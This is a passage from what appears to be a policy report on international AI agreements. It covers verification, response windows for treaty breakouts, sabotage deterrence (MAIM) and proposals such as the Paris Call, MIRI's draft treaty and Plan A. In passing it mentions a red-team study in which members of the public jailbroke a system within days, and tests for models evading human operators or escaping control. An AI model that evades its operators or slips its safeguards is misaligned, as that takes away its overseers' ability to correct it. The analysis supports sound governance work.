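Even a successful inspection can cause alarm. Chinese inspectors might confirm that an American company had kept to a compute limit, but also discover that its training methods were a year ahead of their own. This would make them fear the United States more, even as they gained trust in the company's figures. American inspectors might find that China was much weaker than it looked, which could tempt Washington to press its advantage. Daley notes that the side in front has less reason to accept monitoring if it expects its lead to last, because the warning monitoring provides mostly helps the side behind.

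Incident channels avoid most of these problems because they require so little of states. Vaynman and Volpe recommend a similar approach for technologies in the dead zone. They argue that states should try to manage each other's behaviour instead of limiting what they possess, since outsiders can often see the effects of an action without looking inside the system that caused it. They accept that a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

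The sender faces the same trade-off when it has to prove that an intrusion was an accident, as in the imagined Medicare case, because the agent's instructions and logs could reveal what else the agent can do. There, the sender would at least be deciding whether to share one set of files after a particular event, whereas an inspection agreement would require it to accept a rival's access before knowing what the inspectors would find.

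## How early cheating must be found, and what follows

Finding a violation helps a government only if it still has time to respond. The United States formally accused Russia over its banned cruise missile in 2014, about a decade after the first suspected work on it. The United States could tolerate that delay because it kept its long-range nuclear weapons throughout. A government that paused its AI programme while a rival secretly continued might have less than a year to respond.

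In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long a country that has paused would stay ahead of a rival that cheats. He uses this to calculate how early a breakout, meaning a secret or sudden advance beyond what an agreement allows, must be found. Catch-up time is how long the cheating country needs to draw level. The response window is the catch-up time minus the delay in responding, such as the time the other country needs to restart its own programme. If catching up takes 12 months and restarting takes two, inspectors must find the breakout within ten months for the other country to respond in time.

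### How long a lead lasts

In Gan's model, a follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that spreads from the leader. In a simplified version, its monthly progress is

a + δG

Here a is the progress from its own research, G is the gap between the two countries, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

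ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months

Suppose a follower is 100 points and six months behind the leader, and has kept pace by gaining about 16.7 points a month. If 13.3 of those points come from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research, it needs 12 months, not six, to catch a leader that has stopped, because it has less to copy as the gap narrows. By the time the gap is 50 points, it gains only about 10 points a month.

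This suggests how much longer a lead might last if American companies slowed down, but the 12 months is an assumption. Gan took it from the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed AI scenarios, and adjusted the model to fit it. In the full model, where AI also speeds up research, diffusion has to supply 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress to produce a 12-month lead. Nobody has measured that share for China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates more cautiously that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months.

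The leader can lengthen its window by giving the follower less to copy. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5.

### Why the window shrinks during a pause

If both countries stop improving their models, the gap between them stays the same. But they can keep building data centres, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months but that, because of diminishing returns, research speed doubles only once a year. Under these assumptions, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two.

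A fixed deadline for inspectors to detect cheating would therefore stop working. A one-year limit for finding any breakout would be just enough at the start. But if the follower began to cheat in month 12 and inspectors found out ten months later, they would have met the deadline even though the follower was already ahead. Officials who watched only the gap between the two countries' models would see no sign that their time to respond was running out.

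This result depends on how fast computing power grows. Gan finds that if computing power doubled every three months, the agreement in the main example would last less than 11 months instead of almost 19. An agreement that also slowed chip production should last longer, although chip makers would resist it and other AI users would be worse off.

### How much monitoring is enough

The window sets how quickly inspectors must work, but they don't need to catch every breakout. Gan gives each country the following payoffs, in the order of a prisoner's dilemma:

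| Outcome for one country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both keep to the pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and both end up racing. That threat is credible because racing is worth 1.0 to the victim and waiting only 0.6. Let p be the probability of catching the cheat in time. Cheating does not pay if

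3.2(1 − p) + 1.0p ≤ 2.5, which means p ≥ 0.32

Findings arrive at random, at an average rate of m a month. The chance of at least one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For this to reach 32 per cent, m must be at least 0.383/w. With a 12-month window, inspectors would need to average only one finding every 31 months. If the window halved, they would need findings twice as often.

Each country must also prefer a pause with monitoring to racing. Keeping the pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, but Gan assumes that monitoring at a rate of m a month reduces this advantage by 27m, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.0556 a month. At that rate, monitoring deters cheating only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length in month 18.9, and after that the two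 countries would rather race than accept enough monitoring to deter cheating.

The next table shows how the date moves. It assumes a planned pause of 36 months and, except where stated, an immediate restart.

| Change to the example | Catch-up time needed | Agreement can hold until |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 months | Month 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 7.89 months | Month 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 months | Month 10.9 |
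| Both sides do the same verified safety research | 5.44 months | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 months | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 months | It never starts |

Matched safety research makes keeping the agreement more valuable. Gan estimates that it would cut the risk of catastrophe during cooperation by about a third, which raises the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. Both countries would then pay for more monitoring and have less reason to cheat. If monitoring costs half as much, the end of the pause determines the date of 31.8 months, because after that a cheat could no longer catch up before the leader restarted as planned.

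A 32 per cent chance of detection may deter a rival from cheating, but if it cheats anyway, its breakout would still succeed about two times in three. To reduce that chance of success to 10 per cent, the countries would need six times as much monitoring, which would cost more than three times what they gain from cooperating. Gan's condition is therefore reassuring only if the rival's leaders weigh gains and losses roughly as they do in the model.

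Agreements are harder to keep when the two countries are more alike. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, even if its models were six months behind, so the agreement could not start at the original monitoring cost. If their models were equally good, the first to cheat would immediately take the lead, and an agreement could work only if a small lead did not matter. Brazil's history suggests that the weaker country may want to catch up before it accepts inspection, but by then an AI agreement would need much more monitoring.

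### What the dates depend on

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. Gan also writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, because it held in every variation Gan tried that had a window.

The dates also depend on how dangerous governments think a race would be. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, AI development at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If governments believed this, the leader would at first rather let a rival cheat than restart the race, so its threat to restart it would not be credible. Safety research during the pause would gradually make a race less dangerous, and the agreement could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If governments believed the risk was 25 per cent, the threat would be credible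 from the start, but the countries would gain so little from cooperating that the agreement would last only a few days.

Gan also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a serious loss. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the beginning overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Being overtaken therefore matters only if the follower can use its temporary lead, perhaps for a cyberattack.

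The biggest omission is the security risk of transparency. Coe and Vaynman consider this risk the main obstacle to arms control, but Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets it reveals. If each unit of monitoring revealed secrets worth as much as the monitoring itself cost, and neither country gained from what it learned, the total cost would double and, according to the table, the agreement would never start. Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public, although in practice inspectors raise false alarms and governments argue about the findings.

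### Inspections, sanctions and restarting

A government that suspects a breakout could first demand a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a site it chooses. The draft treaty with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would use such visits to look for hidden chips. It would also ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility, so inspectors could establish a violation by counting chips, without working out what they were for.

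The host could refuse the visit or move the equipment beforehand. Refusing could count against it, and satellites might detect lorries leaving the building. Delay is the more serious problem. The argument over Russia's missile lasted years, whereas in Gan's example even a one-month delay in responding shortens the agreement by about four months. An AI treaty would need deadlines for visits and for deciding what the evidence means.

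If inspectors confirm the breach, the other parties could impose sanctions. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes this as the usual course, possibly followed by an appeal to the UN Security Council. But the United States and China can each veto the Council's resolutions. Cutting off chips would hurt China more than the United States, and it would not affect chips already installed. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3 months to its catch-up time. Sanctions are more useful against smaller countries, or as a long-term penalty that a government considers when deciding whether to cheat.

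Some proposals would let the parties hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure and stop it by withholding them. This could work much faster than sanctions. However, a government could misuse its keys in an unrelated dispute, and a secret data centre would not have the locks that the keys control. Finke hopes governments will develop such a system but assumes they will not have it. Without it, he thinks, great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, which matter most if countries with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other.

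Restarting development is simpler, because the victim needs nobody's permission. Gan's calculation also relies on this response. But it brings back the race that the agreement was meant to prevent, and a false alarm could end a pause that both sides were keeping. A company would also have to keep its chips and researchers ready for work it was not allowed to do. The threat to restart is most believable when safety research has made a race less dangerous and the leader could restart within days.

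### Threatening sabotage

A government could instead try to stop the forbidden project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that great powers will sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A rival that controlled such a system could dominate them, and one that lost control of it could endanger everyone. The paper calls the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

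Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating responses. A state would begin by spying on the project, then might secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. If that did not work, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's power or cooling systems. Missile strikes would come near the end of the series, followed by threats against targets unrelated to AI. The paper compares the secret sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

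MAIM could support an agreement as well as replace one. Hendrycks and colleagues think states will break treaties not backed by a threat of force, and that the threat of sabotage would give a government leverage to demand inspections. They want rivals to explain in advance which actions would provoke which response, to build data centres far from cities, and to agree not to fortify them. The last idea follows the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers limited their defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

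Critics doubt that states would know when to act. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence. They could also miss a real breakthrough that came from better algorithms. In January 2025, a DeepSeek model that had needed much less hardware than leading American models surprised senior American policymakers. A government that expected its rival to attack on weak evidence might decide to attack first.

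Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, and that MAIM at least includes steps to reduce them, such as inspections. They would treat fully automated AI research as a clear reason for sabotage. When another critic, David Abecassis, objected that such research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, they answered that most projections range from months to years. They also think red lines can be vague. No rival has used a cyberattack to shut down the American power grid, although the United States has never said exactly how much damage would bring a nuclear response.

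Their answer about speed matters more. If automated research took two years, a government would have time to investigate before doing anything violent. If it took two weeks, the government would have to act on suspicion, and clearer procedures would not help much.

A second dispute is about what the threat would achieve. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it might decide to try anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a very determined state might not stop, but say it would have to spend heavily to protect its project, which would reveal its intentions. Sabotage could then slow a breakout even if the threat did not prevent it, giving the other country more time to respond.

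Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could carry out the threat, because he thinks neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection if the threat is to destroy a whole AI industry, but a weaker one if it is to sabotage one large training run. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if companies learned to resist cyberattacks, missiles would be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), each side needs enough visibility and ability to sabotage the other, and governments could deliberately increase both.

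The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weaker than the name suggests. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how valuable victory must be before a nuclear first strike is worth the risk:

V = [I + (1 − π)D] / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of attacking. If D is 100 and I is 10, victory must be worth about 22 to justify the strike when π is 90 per cent, but 1,000 when π is 10 per cent. Nuclear powers stay safe by hiding enough weapons to keep π low. In an AI race, the loser may have no way to retaliate once the winner has its system, so the paper concludes that this kind of deterrence fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because states would attack the project before it was finished. Their reply works only if states find the project early,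 which is also the problem inspectors face.

Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when a country could seize control, and would rather prepare society for a series of smaller dangers. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours making the AI industry better able to survive an attack. However, Mazarr suggests protecting AI facilities by hiding and dispersing them, which would undermine verification by making a forbidden project much harder to find.

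Sabotage would also make an incident channel less useful. Intelligence agencies would have to break into a rival's data centres in peacetime to be ready to damage them. If an AI agent then strayed into a foreign network, its government would find it much harder to convince the other side that this was an accident.

### How a limit ends

A treaty can also end because it has achieved its purpose or because a country leaves. Finke looked at treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none set out conditions for ending the whole agreement once it had succeeded. Their terms mostly dealt with countries that wanted to leave early. An AI agreement needs to handle this better, because governments would be giving up large economic benefits for as long as the limit lasted.

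Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing a compute limit by whether they track the real danger, how easily the parties can verify them, how much freedom they leave states, and whether earlier treaties used them successfully. The table gives his ratings for four of these conditions.

| Condition | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | Leaves states free | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | Medium | High |
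| No serious AI incidents occur | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety and society's defences have improved enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

A year without incidents would be weak evidence that stronger models would be safe, because it would only show that existing models were fairly safe under the limit. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an incident on purpose. Evidence about safety methods is more relevant but harder to judge. In one study that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system, and none got it to produce harmful output in all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Countries that had relaxed a treaty's limit because of the first result would have done so too soon.

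Somebody also has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. A council of experts could do it, but a government that worried more about unemployment than about rogue AI might reject the council's decision, and might refuse to join a treaty that made that decision final. Finke would have a new organisation propose the conditions and the governments approve them. The governments would have five years to agree, with the limit already in force. If they failed, they could extend the limit for two more years or let it end. This divides the work sensibly, but any government that wanted the limit to end could withhold its approval and wait.

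A planned end to a pause affects compliance in two ways. If the leader will restart soon anyway, a follower has little reason to cheat, since it could not catch up in time. But companies that expect the pause to end will lobby hard as the date approaches and prepare for it by buying chips and planning large training runs. In Gan's model, extra chips also shorten the response window while the pause lasts. A treaty with a fixed end should therefore limit such preparations as well as training.

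An open-ended pause avoids the rush before a deadline but has to last longer. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* predicts that a permanent pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and points out that a longer pause gives a secret project more time to succeed. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Semafor describes as a temporary pause by the United States and China, would last five years. That is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example, so the plan would need cheaper monitoring, slower growth in computing power or some other change to last that long.

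Finke would also let a country withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He has in mind a country outside the treaty that suddenly acquires enough chips to compete. Four months is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a leading AI data centre. Without such an outsider, he would not include the right to withdraw. The United States used a similar clause to leave the ABM Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many governments still do not accept that it has left.

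If a country gives honest notice of withdrawal, the other parties can start preparing the same day, without inspectors having to detect anything. The four-month notice period is shorter than the 6.89-month critical window, but a country that gives honest notice has not yet begun its breakout when the period starts. The danger is that a country cheats first and gives notice when it is almost ready, so inspections would have to continue at full strength until the last day of the notice period.

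## Proposed AI agreements compared

By December 2026, governments, companies and researchers had proposed AI agreements ranging from a voluntary declaration to joint control of almost every AI chip in the world. They can be compared by what each would limit, who would check compliance, what the parties would have to disclose, what would follow a breach, and how much trust each would need at the start and might build by the end.

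### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about fifty political leaders, company heads and researchers, some by video. Six governments and ten companies then signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists the governments as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, while Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also names Japan. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but Google and Meta did not. Neither the United States nor China signed, though the US Treasury secretary attended.

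According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the developers who signed promised to publish what they know about their systems' abilities and risks, to let qualified outsiders test them, and to build in a way to shut them down. The tests would focus especially on cyberattacks, on nuclear, biological and chemical dangers, and on loss of control. Governments promised to clarify who is liable when AI causes large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. All signatories would strengthen early warnings of serious incidents and consider a dedicated international body or procedure for cooperation, but they did not agree to limit what anyone builds.

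The most useful commitment may be a public repository of test results in a standard format. It would let officials compare two companies' models without interpreting each company's own description of the danger. However, the repository would exclude sensitive results, and the most worrying results are the most likely to count as sensitive.

A signatory that broke its promises would face embarrassment but no other penalty. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found that the French government's announcement included no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the content but expected it to fail unless regulators followed it up.

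### Safety work in parallel

The United States and China could also each make AI safer for their own reasons and exchange only what helps both. Sheehan (2026) calls this "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Officials would warn each other of new threats and share ways to test models for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading a human operator. Experts could discuss less sensitive subjects in unofficial meetings.

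Sheehan proposes sharing techniques that improve safety much more than capability. If a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, Americans should probably want even an adversary to adopt it. The rule is sensible but hard to apply, because nobody has a way to measure such percentages. A developer could also use a good test of whether a model can design a pathogen as a training target. If technical exchanges look too risky, Sheehan suggests that the two sides discuss general approaches to testing instead.

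He considers trust between the two countries unrealistic at present and also unnecessary. He wants each side to become confident that the other understands the technology and its risks, whatever the other's intentions. If China promises to take a risk seriously, American officials need not rely on the promise. They can ask how Chinese developers test for that risk, and he thinks a long conversation often reveals whether someone has thought hard about the problem. This would help with accidents caused by ignorance, but it would help less if a government understood a danger and decided to accept it.

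Sheehan insists that the dialogue must not become a place where China trades safety measures for American chips. He argues that a government that adopts such measures only as a concession will carry them out badly. Keeping safety separate from chips may be difficult, since the AI dialogue is already tied to the trade talks.

Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider joint research as well as exchange. They judge each area by whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival a chance to do harm. They find relatively little risk in research on verification methods and shared protocols. For example, engineers from two rival countries could design a current sensor for data centres together while revealing little about their countries' best models, and each government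 would have more reason to trust a device its own engineers had helped design.

### Certifying governments

In Foreign Affairs, Trager (2026), an AI governance researcher at the University of Oxford, proposes an international standards body that would assess governments without sending inspectors to companies. He sees little hope at present of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development, but thinks governments could set up the body within months.

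His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which works against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 countries created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. Its assessors judge whether a country's laws and regulators stop suspicious payments, rather than visiting banks to look for them. Countries that fail go on a grey list or a black list, and banks elsewhere must examine business with blacklisted countries more closely. A bank that makes a mistake with a high-risk client can face fines in the billions, so many banks stop dealing with the listed country.

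An AI body could require its members to ban the release of models that pose serious biological risks and to make companies accept outside testing. Members might also have to ensure that AI systems develop their own successors only under close supervision and with a way to stop them. Assessors could check much of this by reading a country's laws, and could get more data from developers and the companies that supply their computing power. Members could refuse to import AI services from badly regulated countries or to export chips and the most capable models to them. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that print the finest circuits, and South Korea could withhold memory chips.

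Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) had already described how such a system might spread. To be certified, a country might have to apply the import and export rules itself. If the Netherlands joined, South Korea would need a certificate to keep buying Dutch chipmaking machines, and to get one it would have to stop selling memory chips to countries outside the system. Each new member would increase the trade that countries lose by staying out.

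The published laws show what a government has ordered, but not whether it enforces its orders. A country could require companies to report incidents but never punish those that don't, or it could exempt its armed forces. Money-laundering investigators have an advantage because a payment between countries leaves records in both. A training run may leave no record abroad, and a company that trains on its own chips has no outside supplier to report it.

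The trade penalty also works better against some countries than others. The FATF could rely on American support and the importance of the dollar from the start. Trager thinks the United States and China would probably join, especially if their trading partners did. But Taiwan, which relies on American military support, would be very unlikely to refuse to sell chips to the United States. China already has trouble buying the best chips, so the threat of losing access to them would be weaker. Certification would be more attractive to China if it brought relief from American export controls, which only the United States can offer.

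LaForge and Orr (2026), in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, suggest putting pressure on the companies instead. India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the European Union could require pre-release testing and independent audits for any AI company that wants to sell in their combined markets. This could work without the US government's agreement, because American companies want the customers. It would do little about military systems or models that companies use only internally.

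### A halt lasting decades

The most restrictive proposal is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose researchers think developers are not on course to make superintelligence safe. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would stop progress towards superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely, which might take decades.

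The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. MIRI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the permitted maximum. People could keep using existing models, including those that exceeded the limit. The draft would also ban some research, because better algorithms can produce more capable models with the same computing power.

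The United States and China would govern MIRI's proposed agreement through an executive council, which other countries could join later, and a technical body would carry out the checks. MIRI wants the council to have few members so that it can change the rules quickly. It wants almost every country to obey those rules because it estimates that developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped.

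The draft addresses low trust by supporting both joint inspections and each government's own intelligence work. A related treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is more detailed. Under Article IX of that treaty, auditors would work permanently inside organisations whose projects are hard to tell apart from forbidden research. Their reports to the council would keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible, to protect the secrets of individuals and governments.

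After a breach, the parties could impose sanctions, deny visas, and finally disrupt the forbidden project. *Article V*, from If Anyone Builds It, would gather chips at declared sites partly to make them easier to destroy if a country persisted in a breach. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the same source, would also require each party to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against superintelligence projects in countries that had not joined.

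MIRI acknowledges that its draft agreement would give up America's lead and some of the benefits of better AI, could expose secrets, and would create openings for authoritarian governments. It accepts these drawbacks because it considers even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction intolerable. A government that thought the chance was much smaller would find the draft very hard to justify. MIRI also acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

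### A ceiling that rises

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a story about the years to 2040 and calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown", in which developers in several countries would keep improving AI, but more slowly.

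Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, describes how the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move them into data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. Both countries would then let their companies build more capable AI up to a shared ceiling, which they would raise together. In the mid-2030s, with AI about as capable as the most gifted people, they would pause development and use those systems to work out how to make stronger ones safe. Other countries would have little say, but would get access to the AI and a share of the wealth.

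The AI Futures Project expects to locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. As a rough guide, suppose China has a tenth of the world's 20 million or so leading AI chips and hides 1.5 per cent of them, or 30,000 chips. If they performed like H100s and ran at 40 per cent of full speed, they could exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a day. Matching the compute used to train Grok 4 would take about 16 months. The AI Futures Project thinks a hidden programme would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage, so Plan A could work despite a gap that would make MIRI's ban easy to break. This estimate is one reason the project doesn't want the slowdown to last much longer than a decade or two.

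Companies would also have to reveal their research. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* says in its subtitle that people could then learn what is dangerous and stop doing it. But an American company that published its methods would give Chinese competitors information that inspectors might otherwise have had to steal. That makes sense if both countries will keep to the same ceiling anyway, but an official in Washington who expects the agreement to fail would see much less reason for it.

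### Stopping the other side's chips

Plan A relies on the threat of "mutually assured compute destruction". Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives the example of American data centres in Mongolia, whose chips would run only while China kept sending them encrypted messages. If China detected a breach, it could withhold the messages. The United States would have similar power over Chinese chips.

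The threat needs to be this severe because chips would pile up during the slowdown, and if the agreement then collapsed, companies could race with far more computing power than they have today. Forethought considers this a minor drawback if the present course would almost certainly end in extinction. But if the risk is 10 per cent and chip shortages would have kept AI research from accelerating suddenly, the stockpile could make matters much worse.

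Several critics think governments would refuse to put themselves in such a position. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains how each country could cripple the other's economy, but not how they would settle a disagreement before it came to that. In one episode of the story, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents shout, threaten and bargain until Xi agrees to a ban. The critic would expect a treaty to provide a better procedure, but understands why this one doesn't, because any tie-breaking vote that suited one country would alarm the other.

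The same critic doubts, as critics of MAIM do, that governments could tell when to carry out such a threat. A country whose economy relied less on AI chips might gain by shutting down everyone's. A defender of the plan concedes that governments would have to settle cases as they arose, but argues that they would still be better placed than they are now. That is plausible for small disputes, but a government would be taking a definite new risk to reduce an uncertain one.

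Ordinary users could also lose privacy. According to the critic, the plan would let data centres equivalent to only 100,000 H100s serve consumers with a guarantee that nobody kept their conversations, while data centres equivalent to up to 100 billion H100s could run without one. At those limits, the fully private share would be about one part in a million. The reply accepts that the plan would still work with a much larger private share. But a government that had already installed the monitoring equipment would have little reason of its own to allow that.

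### Five designs side by side

The table covers the five fullest designs. The trust it refers to is trust between the governments.

| Design | What it limits | Who checks | What parties disclose | After a breach | Trust at the start | Trust expected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | Nothing | Outside testers | Known risks, incidents, results that are not sensitive | Embarrassment | Very little | Not a stated aim |
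| Parallel safety work | Nothing | Nobody | Selected tests and warnings | Exchanges may stop | None | Confidence in the rival's understanding |
| Standards body | Dangerous releases and practices, through national law | The body checks governments, which check companies | Laws, with some data from companies | Listing and loss of AI trade | Some, in each government's enforcement | Enough for further measures |
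| MIRI draft | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and some research | A technical body and national intelligence | Chips, their uses, some research | Sanctions, then disruption | Little | Assurance while checks continue |
| Plan A | AI capability, under a rising ceiling | Auditors from both sides | Nearly all chips and research | Each side can stop the other's chips | Little | Joint reliance on AI that both consider safe |

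The least and most demanding agreements are both meant to require little trust, but for different reasons. A government that signs the Paris Call risks almost nothing if others cheat. MIRI's draft and Plan A call for checks that are meant to be thorough enough for a government to join even if it expects its rival to cheat.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that this does not remove the need for trust. Governments would still have to trust the first declarations of computing power, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes. Each would also have to believe that the other would not use inspections to spy. Friedman adds that many of the systems Plan A needs do not exist, although in the story the two countries go from prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*,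 from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, asks whether Beijing would pause while American companies were ahead, even if the technical problems were solved.

Plan A's last stage is unusual because the two governments would trust AI systems more than each other. Around 2040, once they were sure the systems were safe, they would give them the final say over nuclear weapons and similar powers, while people continued to make ordinary policy. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* suggests that AI could also make the agreement more stable before then, as it became better at enforcing promises and detecting lies. But those abilities would be weakest at the start, when the two countries had the least experience of each other's behaviour.

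### Where governments stand

The US government opposes international control of AI. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, rejected any centralised control at a UN Security Council meeting in the autumn of 2026. Days later President Trump announced a voluntary accord with technology companies. The companies promised internal monitoring of their models, outside auditors and independent oversight by their boards, and Trump called these promises "morally binding".

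The United States has been willing to sign declarations that commit it to very little. At a Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration that China signed (Hallam 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). A year later, the United States and China both joined a declaration in New Delhi that critics found too generic to protect the public, according to AFP's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026).

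A column in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo reports that China has announced the formation of the World AI Cooperation Organization with 38 countries, all partners in its Belt and Road programme of overseas investment. The organisation is meant to make AI easier to use in developing countries, partly by investing in infrastructure and transferring technology. The columnist, who oversaw the drafting of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, doubts that it will supply the regulation AI needs. The column also cites a Reuters report that the US State Department was preparing to press American allies to choose a side in AI.

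Many other governments want more than the United States or China has offered. Twenty countries and the European Union have signed a call to keep AI under human control, possibly with a global oversight body, but the United States, China and India did not sign it. On 23 November 2026, Al Jazeera reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called on governments to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight. Britain plans to make AI a priority when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

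The lawyers Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, published on Just Security, that warnings from the heads of AI companies require urgent international legal work.

### What developers have asked for

SecurityWeek reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said at the G7 summit in June 2026 that countries needed an "international forum" to write rules for AI and should not leave safety to technology companies. On 28 July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request.

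The request was for the means to slow down, which a government could grant without slowing anything. Dario Amodei of Anthropic later went further, in an essay described in Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. He called for a global slowdown and wrote that competition for customers could make the risks worse. The companies have given up little so far by making these statements. Still, the statements weaken the familiar argument that AI companies would all resist an agreement. They also mean that the US government is more opposed to international control than two of the companies it would be protecting.

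### Whether small steps lead to larger ones

Trager expects his standards body to prepare the way for stronger measures, and the FATF's history is his best evidence. The FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its rules. It adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. It could hardly have acted so quickly if governments had still been arguing about whether to create it.

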